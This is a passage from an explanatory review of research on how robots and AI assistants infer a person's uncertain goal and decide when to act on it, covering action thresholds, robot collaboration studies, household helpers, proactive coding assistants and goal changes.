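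Suppose the person has a 0.45 probability of reaching for each of the two left-hand boxes and a 0.05 probability for each of the two right-hand boxes. A robot that needs a probability above 0.50 before it acts would stand still. A robot that uses all four probabilities can start moving to the right, because each box there is 95 per cent likely to be free.

Pellegrinelli and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others in a study of 28 people, but excluded two from the analysis for not following the instructions. One of the other algorithms stamped the boxes in a random order, regardless of what the person did. The other waited until one box reached 50 per cent confidence as the person's goal, chose a different box, and stopped monitoring the person until it had finished stamping.

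| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Whole belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which a collision occurred | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Average time for the robot to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Average time for both to finish | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. People also idled less with the whole-belief robot (0.46 seconds) than with the fixed-order one (1.62 seconds). The study did not establish a difference in idling between the whole-belief robot and the one that predicted first.

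The whole-belief robot was safer but slower, partly because it kept replanning its movements. The difference in total time between it and the predict-then-act robot could be due to chance. People's ratings did not depend on the algorithm, but they were lower after a collision.

The comparison doesn't show that averaging over goals prevented the collisions. The predict-then-act robot stopped watching once it had chosen a box, so it could not react if the person changed direction. If it had kept watching and been able to turn back, it might have avoided some collisions too.

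### Why averaging can undervalue information

Pellegrinelli and colleagues' algorithm uses a shortcut called hindsight optimization, or QMDP, which assumes that the robot will know the person's goal from the next moment onwards. The algorithm then only has to solve the task once for each goal and average the results. An exact calculation would have to consider everything the robot might learn and how it would respond, which is impractical for an arm that can move in infinitely many ways.

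A robot that expects to learn the goal without effort will never spend time finding it out. Suppose the helper at the table can again ask a question that takes 1 second. Asking at the start is worth 3 seconds, while watching is worth only 0.16. But a helper using the shortcut assumes that the partner's next step will reveal the goal, so it expects to save 3.5 seconds by watching that step and does not ask.

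The helper makes the same mistake after each step. If it could only watch or commit, it would wait for seven steps in the same direction before committing, and by then only half a second would be left to save. The shortcut therefore makes the helper ask too little and wait too long.

This matters less in the gift-wrapping task. The robot can soon tell from the person's hand which box they are going to, and it can usually make progress in the meantime. Pellegrinelli and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements don't affect the person's, so the robot could do nothing to learn the goal sooner. Javdani and colleagues argue that the shortcut suits a joystick for similar reasons, since the user constantly supplies new evidence and may get frustrated if the robot keeps testing what they want.

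A helper can avoid the error by planning for what it will actually learn. For each step the partner might take next, it works out what it would then believe and do. The 0.30 seconds for watching a third step came from this kind of calculation. Under this third policy, the helper judges information by the decisions it would change, so it can ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption and stop watching when more evidence would come too late.

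When a helper plans ahead, the number of possible sequences doubles with every step, even if the partner can only go to one of two shelves. Planning ahead also depends on a good model of the partner. If the partner's steps are less informative than the helper thinks, the helper will overestimate the benefit of waiting. For a quick physical task with a lot of natural feedback, averaging over the goals is probably good enough. Planning ahead is more useful when the helper has a few distinct options, including asking.

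### Setting off before deciding

So far the helper has either stood still or gone to fetch something, but people often start moving while they are still deciding. Lepora and Pezzulo (2015) used simulations in *Embodied Choice* to study how this affects speed and accuracy.

Their simulated chooser had to move a cursor to one of two targets, each 0.9 seconds away, while noisy evidence about the correct target came in. In the usual model of such decisions, the evidence adds up until it reaches a limit on one side or the other. A higher limit makes decisions slower but more accurate. Lepora and Pezzulo compared four ways of linking this process to movement and varied the limit in each:

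| Strategy | When the cursor starts | Can it change course? | Fastest average time | Errors at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide, then move | When the evidence reaches a limit | No | Close to 0.9 s | Close to 50% |
| Move, then revise | When the evidence reaches a limit | Yes, if the evidence reaches the opposite limit | About 1.2 s | About 12% |
| Prepare | At once, towards a point between the targets | Yes, gradually | About 1.2 s | About 12% |
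| Prepare and commit | At once, towards a point between the targets | Yes, but less easily near a target | About 1 s | About 25% |

Deciding first and then moving was the worst strategy overall, because the chooser ignored evidence that arrived during the movement. Being able to change course reduced errors for the same average time, even though some paths became longer. Setting off at once towards the middle was better still, and came close to the accuracy of an imaginary chooser that could reach a target instantly.

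The middle path is like a general action because it brings the cursor closer to both targets. A helper could likewise walk to a spot between the fridge and the ladle while watching the partner. This would save time if both items were in roughly the same direction, but not if they were at opposite ends of the kitchen.

The fourth strategy treats the cursor's position as extra evidence. As the cursor gets closer to one target, the chooser needs stronger evidence to turn back. This allows very fast responses but causes more errors. The strategy is partly reasonable, because a helper who has almost reached the fridge can get the milk quickly and would take much longer to get the ladle. But Lepora and Pezzulo did not calculate the size of this effect from what would be lost by turning back. In the setting they used, once the cursor is 40 per cent closer to one target than to the other, its position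 counts for as much as all the evidence needed to reach a limit. A helper who committed that strongly would make too many serious mistakes at the dinner table.

Lepora and Pezzulo also compared the simulated paths with those of people using a mouse to judge whether strings of letters were words. They measured the average area between each path and a line down from the chosen target, which is larger when paths head less directly for the target. The area was 1.03 for people, 1.06 for the strategy with commitment, 1.25 for preparation alone, and 0.75 and 0.91 for the two strategies that waited for a limit. However, the simulation with commitment averaged 1 second and the others 1.5 seconds, and the results depend on how noisy the evidence is, so they are weak evidence that people commit in this way.

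People do not always head for the middle. Most people who received cubes across a table waited until they could reach straight for the right place, perhaps because a reach is harder to redirect than a mouse movement. The simulations also omit any effect that changing course might have on a partner.

### Costs that are hard to measure in seconds

The action threshold is based on the assumption that any mistake can be fixed in a few more seconds, but if the helper pours milk into clear soup, nobody can take it out again. Making C very large would not always prevent such a mistake, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. Tang and colleagues instead exclude some actions before comparing the rest. An agent may consider an action only if it has permission and the probability of a severe loss is below a set limit.

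Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and pouring the milk would cause a severe loss if the meal were soup. The helper would then need to be 99 per cent sure of tea, which takes 12 steps in the same direction. At half a second per step, the possible saving is gone after eight steps. The helper should therefore bring the milk to the table and let the partner pour it.

Tang and colleagues also say that an agent must not infer permission from behaviour. Someone who accepted help with one email has not agreed to let an assistant send the next one. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask, but must not act in the meantime.

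People may also dislike losing control, even when the help is correct. In a small trial by Javdani and colleagues, ten people picked up objects faster with a robot arm that acted on its whole belief than with one that predicted a goal first, but they felt less in control. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". If every uninvited action has a fixed cost of k, whether it is right or wrong, the benefit falls to B − k and the cost of a mistake rises to C + k. The threshold becomes:

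(C + k) ÷ (B + C)

If the partner dislikes uninvited help as much as losing 1 second, the threshold at the start rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and the spoons, which saved only 1 second, are no longer worth fetching. General actions are safe even if the AI guesses the wrong goal, but they may still bother a partner who would prefer to do the job alone.

All of these calculations also assume that the probabilities are right. A helper that counts one habit as four separate pieces of evidence, as in the earlier example of the partner who always walks round the same side of the table, will put the probability of tea at 0.84 when it should be 0.60. After four steps, it expects to save 0.68 seconds by fetching the milk, but it will lose 1.2 seconds on average. Javdani and colleagues warn that a robot can also make itself overconfident if it moves a shared arm towards the goal it thinks likely and then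 treats that movement as the user's. Their system avoids this by inferring the goal only from the user's joystick input.

Fu and colleagues found that a calculated threshold can do worse than a fixed one when the probabilities are poor. They tested several rules on recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activities, and scored them by F1, which rewards offering help when it is wanted and penalises unwanted offers. With a language model's unadjusted probabilities, a fixed threshold of 0.50 scored 81 per cent. A threshold calculated from the costs and the estimated need scored 70 per cent, and one based on the costs alone scored 47 per cent.

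The full system, which Fu and colleagues trained to give more accurate probabilities, scored 87 per cent. A final correction to those probabilities reduced the share of unwanted offers from 25 to 23 per cent. Other language models, rather than users, judged whether help was wanted, although they agreed with people on 89 per cent of a sample. Before using a reported probability of 0.60 in a formula, designers should therefore check how often the assistant is right when it reports that number.

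An AI can also reach the same probability from different kinds of evidence. In *Vision*, a proposal without experiments, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a home assistant that predicts how someone wants the lights, either from many evenings with that person or only from what other people tend to prefer. They propose that the assistant adjust the lights in the first case and only suggest a change in the second.

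An assistant may be unsure of a person's goal because it has little data on them or because their choices vary. For a single decision, the action threshold gives the same answer in both cases if the probabilities are equally accurate, but the assistant has more to learn in the first. If it has never seen this person at dinner, asking tonight could improve its guesses for months. But if it has watched them for a year and they have had tea on half the evenings and soup on the other half, more records will not improve its starting guess. It can still watch which shelf they walk towards tonight, and meanwhile fetch the spoons, which are useful for both.

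## Do people gain when a machine acts before their goal is clear?

In the dinner-table calculations, acting on a guess saves time as long as mistakes waste little time and the probabilities are accurate. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* by comparing robots that adapted to a person's goal at different moments.

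### Robots that replan during the movement

The 196 people in the study played an online game with three virtual robots. In each trial, the player and a robot had to complete five or six tasks scattered across the screen as quickly as possible. Either could do some tasks alone, while others needed both at once. The player clicked on a task to send their figure to it.

The fixed robot planned once at the start and replanned only if it could no longer follow that plan. The reactive robot replanned whenever the player reached a task, and the predictive robot did so while the player's figure was still moving. For half the players, the computer gave the predictive robot the task they had chosen. For the other half, the robot inferred the task from the figure's path by inverse planning, then treated the most probable task as certain.

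The inferring robot's best guess was wrong about 27 per cent of the time. Trials still ended 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the reactive robot, which was 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed one. The robot that always knew the chosen task was 0.69 seconds faster than the reactive robot, so the inferring robot achieved about 68 per cent of the gain from perfect knowledge. If wrong guesses had neither saved nor lost time, it would have achieved 73 per cent, or 0.50 seconds. The comparison is rough, because the two predictive robots had different players and a wrong guess matters more at some moments than at others. But it suggests that wrong guesses did little harm beyond losing the time that right ones would have saved.

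Wrong guesses did little harm, partly because the robot updated its guess and replanned at every step, so it could turn round at once if it had set off for the wrong task. The pair also had to complete every task on the screen, so a robot that misjudged the player's destination could still do something useful. Of the 39 one-person tasks, the inferring robot completed 4.0 more than the reactive robot, while the robot that knew the player's choice completed only 2.3 more than the reactive robot. Liu and colleagues suspect that wrong guesses sent the inferring robot to other tasks.

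The tea-or-soup helper has a harder task than the robots in the game, which were given the goal and only had to infer the player's next move. The helper has to infer what the finished table should look like, so the wrong item may be useless.

Players preferred the predictive robots, and the preference grew with experience. On seven-point scales for qualities such as trust and fluency, players rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one. However, they did not steer their own figures. After each click, the figure followed a preset curve that began off to one side, because a straight path would have revealed the task almost immediately. The researchers also picked layouts where they expected the predictive and reactive robots to perform very differently, some favouring each, so the gain might differ in typical layouts.

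People also notice early adaptation in a physical robot. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people carried an object to one of four places while a mobile robot came to meet them. A reactive version drove towards the person's current position, and an anticipatory version drove towards where it predicted they would be 2.5 seconds later. People thought the anticipatory version was better at doing the right thing at the right time and contributed more to fluency, but their answers to half of the 14 questions about the robots' performance did not clearly differ between the two versions.

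Such ratings are a poor measure of time saved. A third version of the robot, which also tried to draw people towards a place closer to itself, took 8.3 seconds longer on average, yet people rated its speed just as appropriate.

### When the finished result is unknown

In Puig and colleagues' simulated apartments, a household helper has to infer a person's goal, which might be laying a table, stocking a fridge or loading a dishwasher. The dishwasher alone had 315 possible goals. In one run, the helper stood still until the person took a fork, then went to fetch a plate. It became certain that the goal involved the table only two steps later, when the person walked towards it.

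With a simulated person, this helper saved more time than several simpler ones. One sampled goals at random, without inferring anything from the person's actions, and took the step most common among those goals. It relied entirely on general actions and gave little benefit. Another acted only on the single most probable goal and also did worse, especially when its goal predictor had little training data. When ten people replaced the simulated person, the three helpers they tried ranked in the same order.

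When the researchers stopped the helper from putting back unneeded objects, it made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the apartment and was slightly less useful.

### Training a small model to consider several goals

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same household planner but inferred the goals with a small language model. Recordings of people's actions rarely include their goals, so there are few correct answers to train on. The researchers instead rewarded the model for proposing goals that explained the recorded actions.

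At each moment in a recording, the model proposes several goals and gives each a probability, q. A planner or a larger language model then estimates how likely the recorded actions would be under each goal. Each goal also has a prior probability. The model receives this reward:

reward = sum of [q × log(P(actions | goal) × P(goal))] − sum of [q × log q]

The first sum favours plausible goals that explain the actions well. Subtracting the second sum gives an entropy bonus, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

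In the tea-or-soup example, one step towards the tea shelf gave products of 0.30 for tea and 0.20 for soup. With natural logarithms, the reward peaks at −0.69 when the model gives tea a probability of 0.60 and soup 0.40, as Bayes' rule does. Certainty in tea gives a reward of −1.20. Without the entropy bonus, certainty in tea would have the highest reward, so training would teach the model to put all the probability on one goal.

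Without the prior, a goal that included every object in the apartment could explain almost any action. In the household tests, a larger language model scored each goal by how much sense it made, and loading an apple into the dishwasher scored very low.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a grid world. A simulated person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and the helper had to work out which two. Two models gave speed-ups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent after training, but almost none before it. A speed-up of 24.5 per cent means the person would take 24.5 per cent longer alone, so the help cuts the time by about a fifth.

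GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speed-up in the grid world. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept switching direction and never picked up an object before the task ended. The robots in Liu and colleagues' game also replanned constantly, but each new guess built on the earlier evidence, so it was less likely to change without good reason. In the household tests, a separate algorithm carried the candidate goals from one step to the next, which may partly explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did better there.

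The grid-world comparison was also uneven. Only the trained models received a hint that the person always picked up the nearer object first, and the large models had to answer without extended reasoning so that they could respond in time.

In the household tests with a simulated person, the best trained model, which had four billion parameters, gave a speed-up of 19.1 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. The trained model's speed-up fell to 10.3 per cent when it could propose only one goal, and to 5.2 per cent when the researchers left out the entropy bonus. They think the model became too confident too early without the bonus, which would be consistent with the calculation above. Training helped some models less, and one with three billion parameters reached only 4.3 per cent.

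Twelve students then took the simulated person's place in four household tasks. The table shows the average number of steps they needed:

| Task | Alone | With the untrained small model | With the trained small model | With Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| Third | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Fourth | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speed-up | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

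The untrained model slowed people down in two of the four tasks, so help based on poor guesses can be worse than no help. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, and a study with four tasks would probably miss a modest difference. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so these figures don't measure how well the best current systems would do.

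### Choosing help by its expected saving

A helper can get much of the benefit by averaging over the possible goals, even if it never identifies the right one. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, showed this in a simulated building where an actor collects keys and opens doors to reach one of two to six possible goals. Like the gift-wrapping robot, their helper chooses its next action by weighing all the possible goals according to how likely it thinks each one is.

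In one example, opening a blue door shortens the actor's route to the red goal from 17 steps to 11. If the red goal has a probability of 0.8 and the door is useless for the other goal, opening it saves an expected 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 steps. Picking up the blue key saves nothing by itself, so the helper assigns it the same value as opening the door.

The researchers compared five helpers. The actor needed 40 steps on average without help, and the table shows how many of these each helper saved:

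| How the helper chose | Two goals | Four goals | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest key and door | 1.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Average over all goals, without inferring which is likelier | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Commit to the likeliest goal after six steps | 11.4 | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Commit when a goal passes a threshold | 14.5 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Average over goals, with continuous inference | 14.4 | 17.0 | 13.7 |

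The helper that averaged without inferring anything saved about three quarters as much as the best helper, and did slightly better than the one that committed after six steps. General steps were therefore much more useful here than in Puig and colleagues' apartments, perhaps because there were at most six goals.

The threshold helper did as well as the best helper when there were two goals but worse when there were more. Its threshold was very low, though. It committed to a goal once that goal's probability was 0.05 above an even share, which is 0.55 with two goals and 0.25 with five, and it never switched afterward. A higher threshold or the ability to switch might have closed the gap.

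Shen and colleagues also tested the helpers with an actor that made some of its moves at random. When half of the moves were random, the actor needed 144 steps alone, 76 with the best helper and 78 with the helper that averaged without inference. An erratic partner may therefore benefit more from help, even though inferring their goal adds less to that benefit.

No people took part in these tests. The helper could walk through walls, and its own effort did not count. Even with these advantages, the best helper saved steps in only 65 per cent of trials, so the results are better evidence about which policy to choose than about how much a person would gain.

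### When waiting for confidence takes too long

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) argue that when there are many possible goals, a helper can run out of time if it waits until it is confident of one. In the tea-or-soup example, six steps raised the belief in tea above 0.90. With 315 equally likely goals, as with the dishwasher, passing 0.90 takes 20 such steps, even if every step separates the correct goal equally well from all the others.

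Their framework sorts robots into three levels by how much they know. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. A collaborative robot knows only the goal, as in Liu and colleagues' game. An unprompted robot knows neither. At each level, they measure the robot's benefit by comparing the outcome with what the person would have done alone. The robot can save effort or make more goals reachable, but it can also create extra work when the person has to undo a mistake.

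Patel and Chernova's robot, GAP, is designed to avoid the delay by learning habits. It infers a person's current goal from their actions, and uses the time of day and earlier goals to predict what they will want next. If someone has coffee at eight every morning, GAP can learn this and bring the cup before they move.

The researchers tested GAP and three other methods in simulated homes. A language model, GPT-4o mini, played the person and decided whether to accept each robot action, undo it or move the object somewhere else. In a second version, the simulated person followed their usual routine and corrected a misplaced object when they needed it.

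| Method | Net actions saved, person played by a language model | Net actions saved, person following a routine |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | −174.5% | 19.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of the next actions | 44.4% | 51.3% |

A result of −159.9 per cent means that the robot added about 1.6 actions for every action the person would have taken alone. SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, two methods that predict a person's next action from past routines, had done well when researchers compared their predictions with fixed recordings. But that comparison did not count the extra work a person has to do after a robot's mistake, such as putting away a bowl it left in the wrong place.

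These figures leave out the extra effort that GAP's help can cause. GAP disturbed 11.7 per cent of the actions that the person simulated by a language model would have taken anyway, for example by moving an object they then had to look for. If each disturbance added as much effort as 1.5 ordinary actions, the net saving of 17.7 per cent would disappear. A real person might also be more or less tolerant than the simulated one. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its poor result as a helper is not strong evidence about current language models.

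### Unasked help for programmers

On-screen assistants for programmers have an advantage over household robots because they can read the code the person is working on. They can also suggest a change without making it, so the person can reject a wrong guess and has nothing to undo.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that people can get more done when a machine helps before their goal is clear. Their assistant used a programmer's code and recent messages to offer short suggestions, which the programmer could expand, preview or ignore. In a controlled experiment, programmers with the assistant completed 12 to 18 per cent more tasks than those with an ordinary chatbot. When suggestions came more often, people still got more done than with the chatbot, but only half as many preferred the assistant.

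The benefit was less clear in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), where 18 computer science students each wrote three small programs. One version of the assistant waited for requests. The other two could also step in at certain moments, such as when a student pasted in several lines of code or kept code selected for 15 seconds. Students took about 19 or 20 seconds to understand and respond to each contribution from these two, compared with 34.5 seconds for the version that waited.

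This did not make the students finish sooner. They averaged about 17 minutes per program, with no clear difference between the versions. They also felt more disrupted when the assistant could step in, particularly when it did not show what it was doing. Faster reading may have saved too little time to matter, or the extra interruptions may have offset the time saved.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied unasked help during ordinary work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant in a programming tool made by JetBrains for five working days. The assistant offered help at three kinds of moment:

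| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a developer saved a finished set of changes (a commit) | 155 | 52% | – |
| After a developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The developers were most receptive when they had just finished a piece of work. An interruption is less disruptive at that point, so the action threshold is lower. One developer said that offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". But the offers differed in content as well as timing. After finished work, the assistant offered to review the code, while after a rejected edit it offered another attempt at what the developer had just turned down. Isolating the effect of timing would require making the same suggestion at different moments.

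Developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to code the assistant suggested unasked and 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. This difference does not show that unasked help saves time, because the timing covered only code that developers accepted or copied, and people may ask for help with harder problems. Two thirds of the developers thought the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27 per cent called its suggestions reliable. The researchers did not measure how much work people completed.

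Stepping in may be riskier in a group. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to solve an escape room with a humanoid robot that either spoke only when addressed or also contributed unprompted. The proactive robot interacted with people much more, but groups with the reactive robot succeeded somewhat more often, at 93 per cent. This difference could be due to chance, but the results don't show that more frequent help improved performance.

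### How much does a wrong act cost?

Accuracy alone does not explain why some of these helpers were useful and others were not. What happens after a wrong guess also differs between the tasks:

| Task | What happens after a wrong guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks on a screen (Liu and colleagues) | The robot turns round or does another task on the list | People finished 0.47 s sooner, although 27% of guesses were wrong |
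| Household tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | The helper fetches an unneeded object or gets in the way | A trained model helped in all four tasks, and an untrained one slowed people down in two |
| Household routines (Patel and Chernova) | The person has to find an object or put it back | From 18% fewer actions to 174% more, with a simulated person |
| Programming (Chen and colleagues) | The person reads a suggestion and ignores it | 12–18% more tasks completed, but people liked frequent suggestions less |

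Even a fairly inaccurate guess can help if the helper can correct its own mistake, but the guess must be better if the person has to correct it. When a language model played the person, about 62 per cent of GAP's actions for a current goal and 53 per cent of those for a future goal were correct. If a correct action saves one step and a wrong one adds one, the action threshold is 0.50, and both kinds of help are worthwhile on average. If a wrong action adds 1.5 steps, the threshold rises to 0.60, and only help with the current goal is worthwhile.

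One wrong on-screen suggestion does very little harm, but the interruptions add up. This may be why programmers could get more done with frequent suggestions and still like them less. A designer who counts only completed tasks would overlook the interruptions, and people who find an assistant annoying may turn it off.

The tasks differ in many other ways, so the table cannot prove that the consequences of mistakes explain the different results. Researchers could test this in Liu and colleagues' game by making the robot finish whatever it starts. If the robot succeeds because it can easily reverse its mistakes, the half-second gain should then shrink, and it might become a loss in the layouts where the robot guessed wrong 40 per cent of the time.

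## How does the AI's own action affect what the person does next?

A partner's next step depends partly on what the helper has just done, and a helper that doesn't account for this can misread the step. If the partner is making either tea or soup and the helper fetches the spoons, the partner can skip the cutlery drawer, a step that looks the same for both goals, and go straight to the cups or the bowls. If the helper fetches the milk instead, a partner who wanted soup might stop the helper, ignore the milk, or give in and make tea.

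### Leaving the revealing choice to the person

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* turns this influence into a method for learning the goal sooner. The researchers look for critical decision points, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. To find them, the robot compares what the person would probably do next under each pair of goals and adds up the differences:

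disagreement at a state = sum over all pairs of goals of D(next actions under one goal, next actions under the other)

D is any symmetric measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. A state is a critical decision point if its total is above a chosen threshold.

While the spoons are still in the drawer, the partner goes to the drawer first for either meal, so D is 0. Suppose that once the spoons are on the table, the partner picks up the cups with a probability of 0.9 if the goal is tea and 0.1 if it is soup, and otherwise picks up the bowls. D is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the two goals are equally likely, the chance of guessing the goal correctly after one more action is 0.5 + D ÷ 2, or 0.90. For a step towards one of the shelves that has a probability of 0.6 under one goal and 0.4 under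 the other, D is only 0.2 and the chance of guessing correctly is 0.60.

The robot plans towards such states while still getting on with the task:

1. It simulates its own moves and the person's replies, up to four moves ahead. To keep this manageable, it follows only the five likeliest actions at each point, which leaves at most 625 sequences.
2. It scores each sequence on how many goals the actions would suit and on how informative they would be about the person's goal.
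3. It takes the first action of the best sequence, watches the person's reply, updates its belief and plans again.

In one example from the research, a robot is helping someone who might be making a parfait or oatmeal. It fetches a spoon, which suits both. The person now has to choose between sugar for a parfait and salt for oatmeal, and picks the sugar. The robot then brings a glass for the parfait.

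The robot learned the goal by doing a general action itself and leaving the specific one to the person. This works well partly because the task's rules require the two to take turns and don't let either wait or repeat an action, so a person who runs out of general actions has to do something specific. In a real kitchen the person could pause, which is much harder to interpret.

### What the robot gained by steering

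The researchers tested the method with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when nobody made a mistake. They compared it with three other methods. Information gain maximisation favours actions that should change the robot's beliefs the most. Bayesian Delegation works out which task each partner is probably doing and acts on the likeliest recipe. The third method also uses critical decision points but ignores what has already happened.

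| Method | Extra steps with a simulated person | Extra steps on a real robot, smoothie | Extra steps on a real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain maximisation | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

With a simulated person, the new method usually made its first correct guess of the recipe in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The version without history did badly because it fetched combinations that no recipe uses, such as a glass and a mixing spoon.

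The real-robot figures come from one attempt at each recipe, with one of the researchers as the partner, so they show only that the method can run on a physical robot. The simulation is stronger evidence, but it may exaggerate the method's advantage over Bayesian Delegation. Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time, so the researchers had to adapt it to taking turns, and they limited it to looking two moves ahead.

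A further test compared the full method with versions that used only one of its two scores. A robot that considered only how general its actions were predicted the goal well but kept avoiding specific jobs, which added steps, while one that considered only the other score wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. The full method did better than either. Still, a helper could probably get much of the early recognition by doing the shared jobs first, without calculating any disagreement.

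The researchers also used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where the other player does not want to reveal anything. The robot seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a place where the hider's possible routes divide. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which route the hider takes. On real robots, with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. A seeker that explored at random needed 39 more steps, and one that always tried to get closer needed 24 more.

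In simulation, the seeker that always tried to get closer kept entering the hider's view and triggering the same evasive manoeuvre, so it learned little about where the hider had been going. A helper can make the same mistake when cooperating with a partner. If the partner steps aside to let a robot pass, the step reflects the robot's path more than the partner's goal.

### When people correct the robot

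A robot's wrong move can also produce useful evidence about the person's goal, because the person may step in to correct it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied whether the timing of a correction helps to reveal the goal. It used data from 120 people who each watched a robot arm put shapes into holes of matching colours 64 times. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or for the wrong colour. People could grab its gripper at any time and guide it, and they did so 3,585 times.

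The researchers trained a model to predict when someone would intervene, given the robot's path and a possible goal. They combined this with a second model based on where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first pushed it:

P(goal | timing, place) is proportional to P(timing | goal, robot's path)^0.8 × P(place | goal)^0.2

Here "place" includes the direction of the first push. If someone grabs the arm while it is still on a sensible path to the blue hole, blue becomes less likely to be their goal, even before the push shows where they want the arm to go.

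For corrections that began within the first 90 per cent of the robot's movement, the combined model inferred the goal more accurately than either timing or place alone. With the latest corrections included, it did worse than place alone. People who corrected the robot that late usually took hold of the gripper close to the right hole, so its position already indicated the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot could use the position where the person let go. Timing is therefore most useful for a robot designed to start helping as soon as someone touches it.

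Many people waited until the robot had almost finished before correcting it, so a lack of correction is weak evidence of approval. Suppose the helper at the table assigns tea a probability of 0.69 and starts carrying the milk over. If a partner who wanted soup would stop it on the way 90 per cent of the time, and one who wanted tea never would, an uninterrupted trip should raise that probability to 0.96. If a partner who wanted soup would stop it only 30 per cent of the time, the probability should rise only to 0.76.

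The right figure also depends on the robot. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A designer therefore can't assume people will correct a new robot at the same point as an old one.

### Noticing that the goal has changed

In the work described so far, the person has known what they wanted from the start. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, developed a method for a robot whose partner switches recipes partway through. The robot keeps several lists of the person's past actions, where the actions in each list could all belong to one recipe, and adds every new action to every list. When no list fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed.

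The AI then decides which past actions are still relevant by dropping the least general ones first, until the rest fit a recipe together with the latest action. It keeps up to three such lists of actions and chooses an action of its own that would be useful across them. For example, if the partner has taken out spoons and teacups and now picks up a soup bowl, no recipe needs all three. Without the teacups, the spoons and the bowl fit soup.

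Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 possible switches between 30 recipes with a simulated person. Their robot recognised the new goal sooner than a Bayesian method that relies mostly on recent actions, and it caused fewer extra steps. Both results held when the simulated person made mistakes at one step in ten. In a single demonstration on a real robot, a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the switch quickly, while the Bayesian method took until the last step.

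The method can detect a change of goal only when the person does something that doesn't fit the old one, so the robot may keep helping with the wrong recipe while the old and new recipes overlap. The method also needed two to five seconds to choose each action, even on a powerful graphics card. That may be acceptable when people take turns, but it is too slow for a handover.

The simulated person switched at random, at most once, whatever the robot did, so the results cannot show how often real people change their minds or whether a robot's help makes them do so.

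### People often keep a goal that is no longer the best

Experiments suggest that people switch destinations less readily than a purely efficient planner would. In the grid game with two equally distant destinations, players often kept their first choice even after a push had made the other one closer. In an earlier version of the game, reported in *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), 35 of 50 people playing alone did this, while a model that always took the most rewarding route never did in 50 simulations.

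People who took longer to reveal a destination were more likely to keep it, perhaps because they had thought about it for longer. In another experiment, players choosing between two destinations came to a fork where one path led to only one of them and the other, equally short, kept both within reach. They tended to take the first path. Someone who has decided on a goal may therefore reveal it before an efficient route requires them to, so a robot would gain less from arranging a choice that reveals it.

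A robot that expects people to reconsider their goal at every step may fail to account for this persistence. Suppose the partner is fetching teacups and the helper moves the soup bowls within easy reach. A model that assumes people act efficiently might predict a switch to soup, but the partner will probably carry on with tea. The helper should be slow to infer a switch just because another goal has become easier.

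How people work together may also affect whether they switch goals. *Should we commit or should we switch?*, a 2026 study, had pairs play games similar to Pac-Man in which a new goal appeared while an old one remained. Pairs who had to coordinate in real time moved to the new goal, but pairs who took turns controlling a single figure kept to the old one. Longer turns strengthened the preference for the old goal, and short turns eliminated it. The real-time and turn-taking games differed in the kind of control as well as in timing, but the effect of turn length suggests that timing itself matters.

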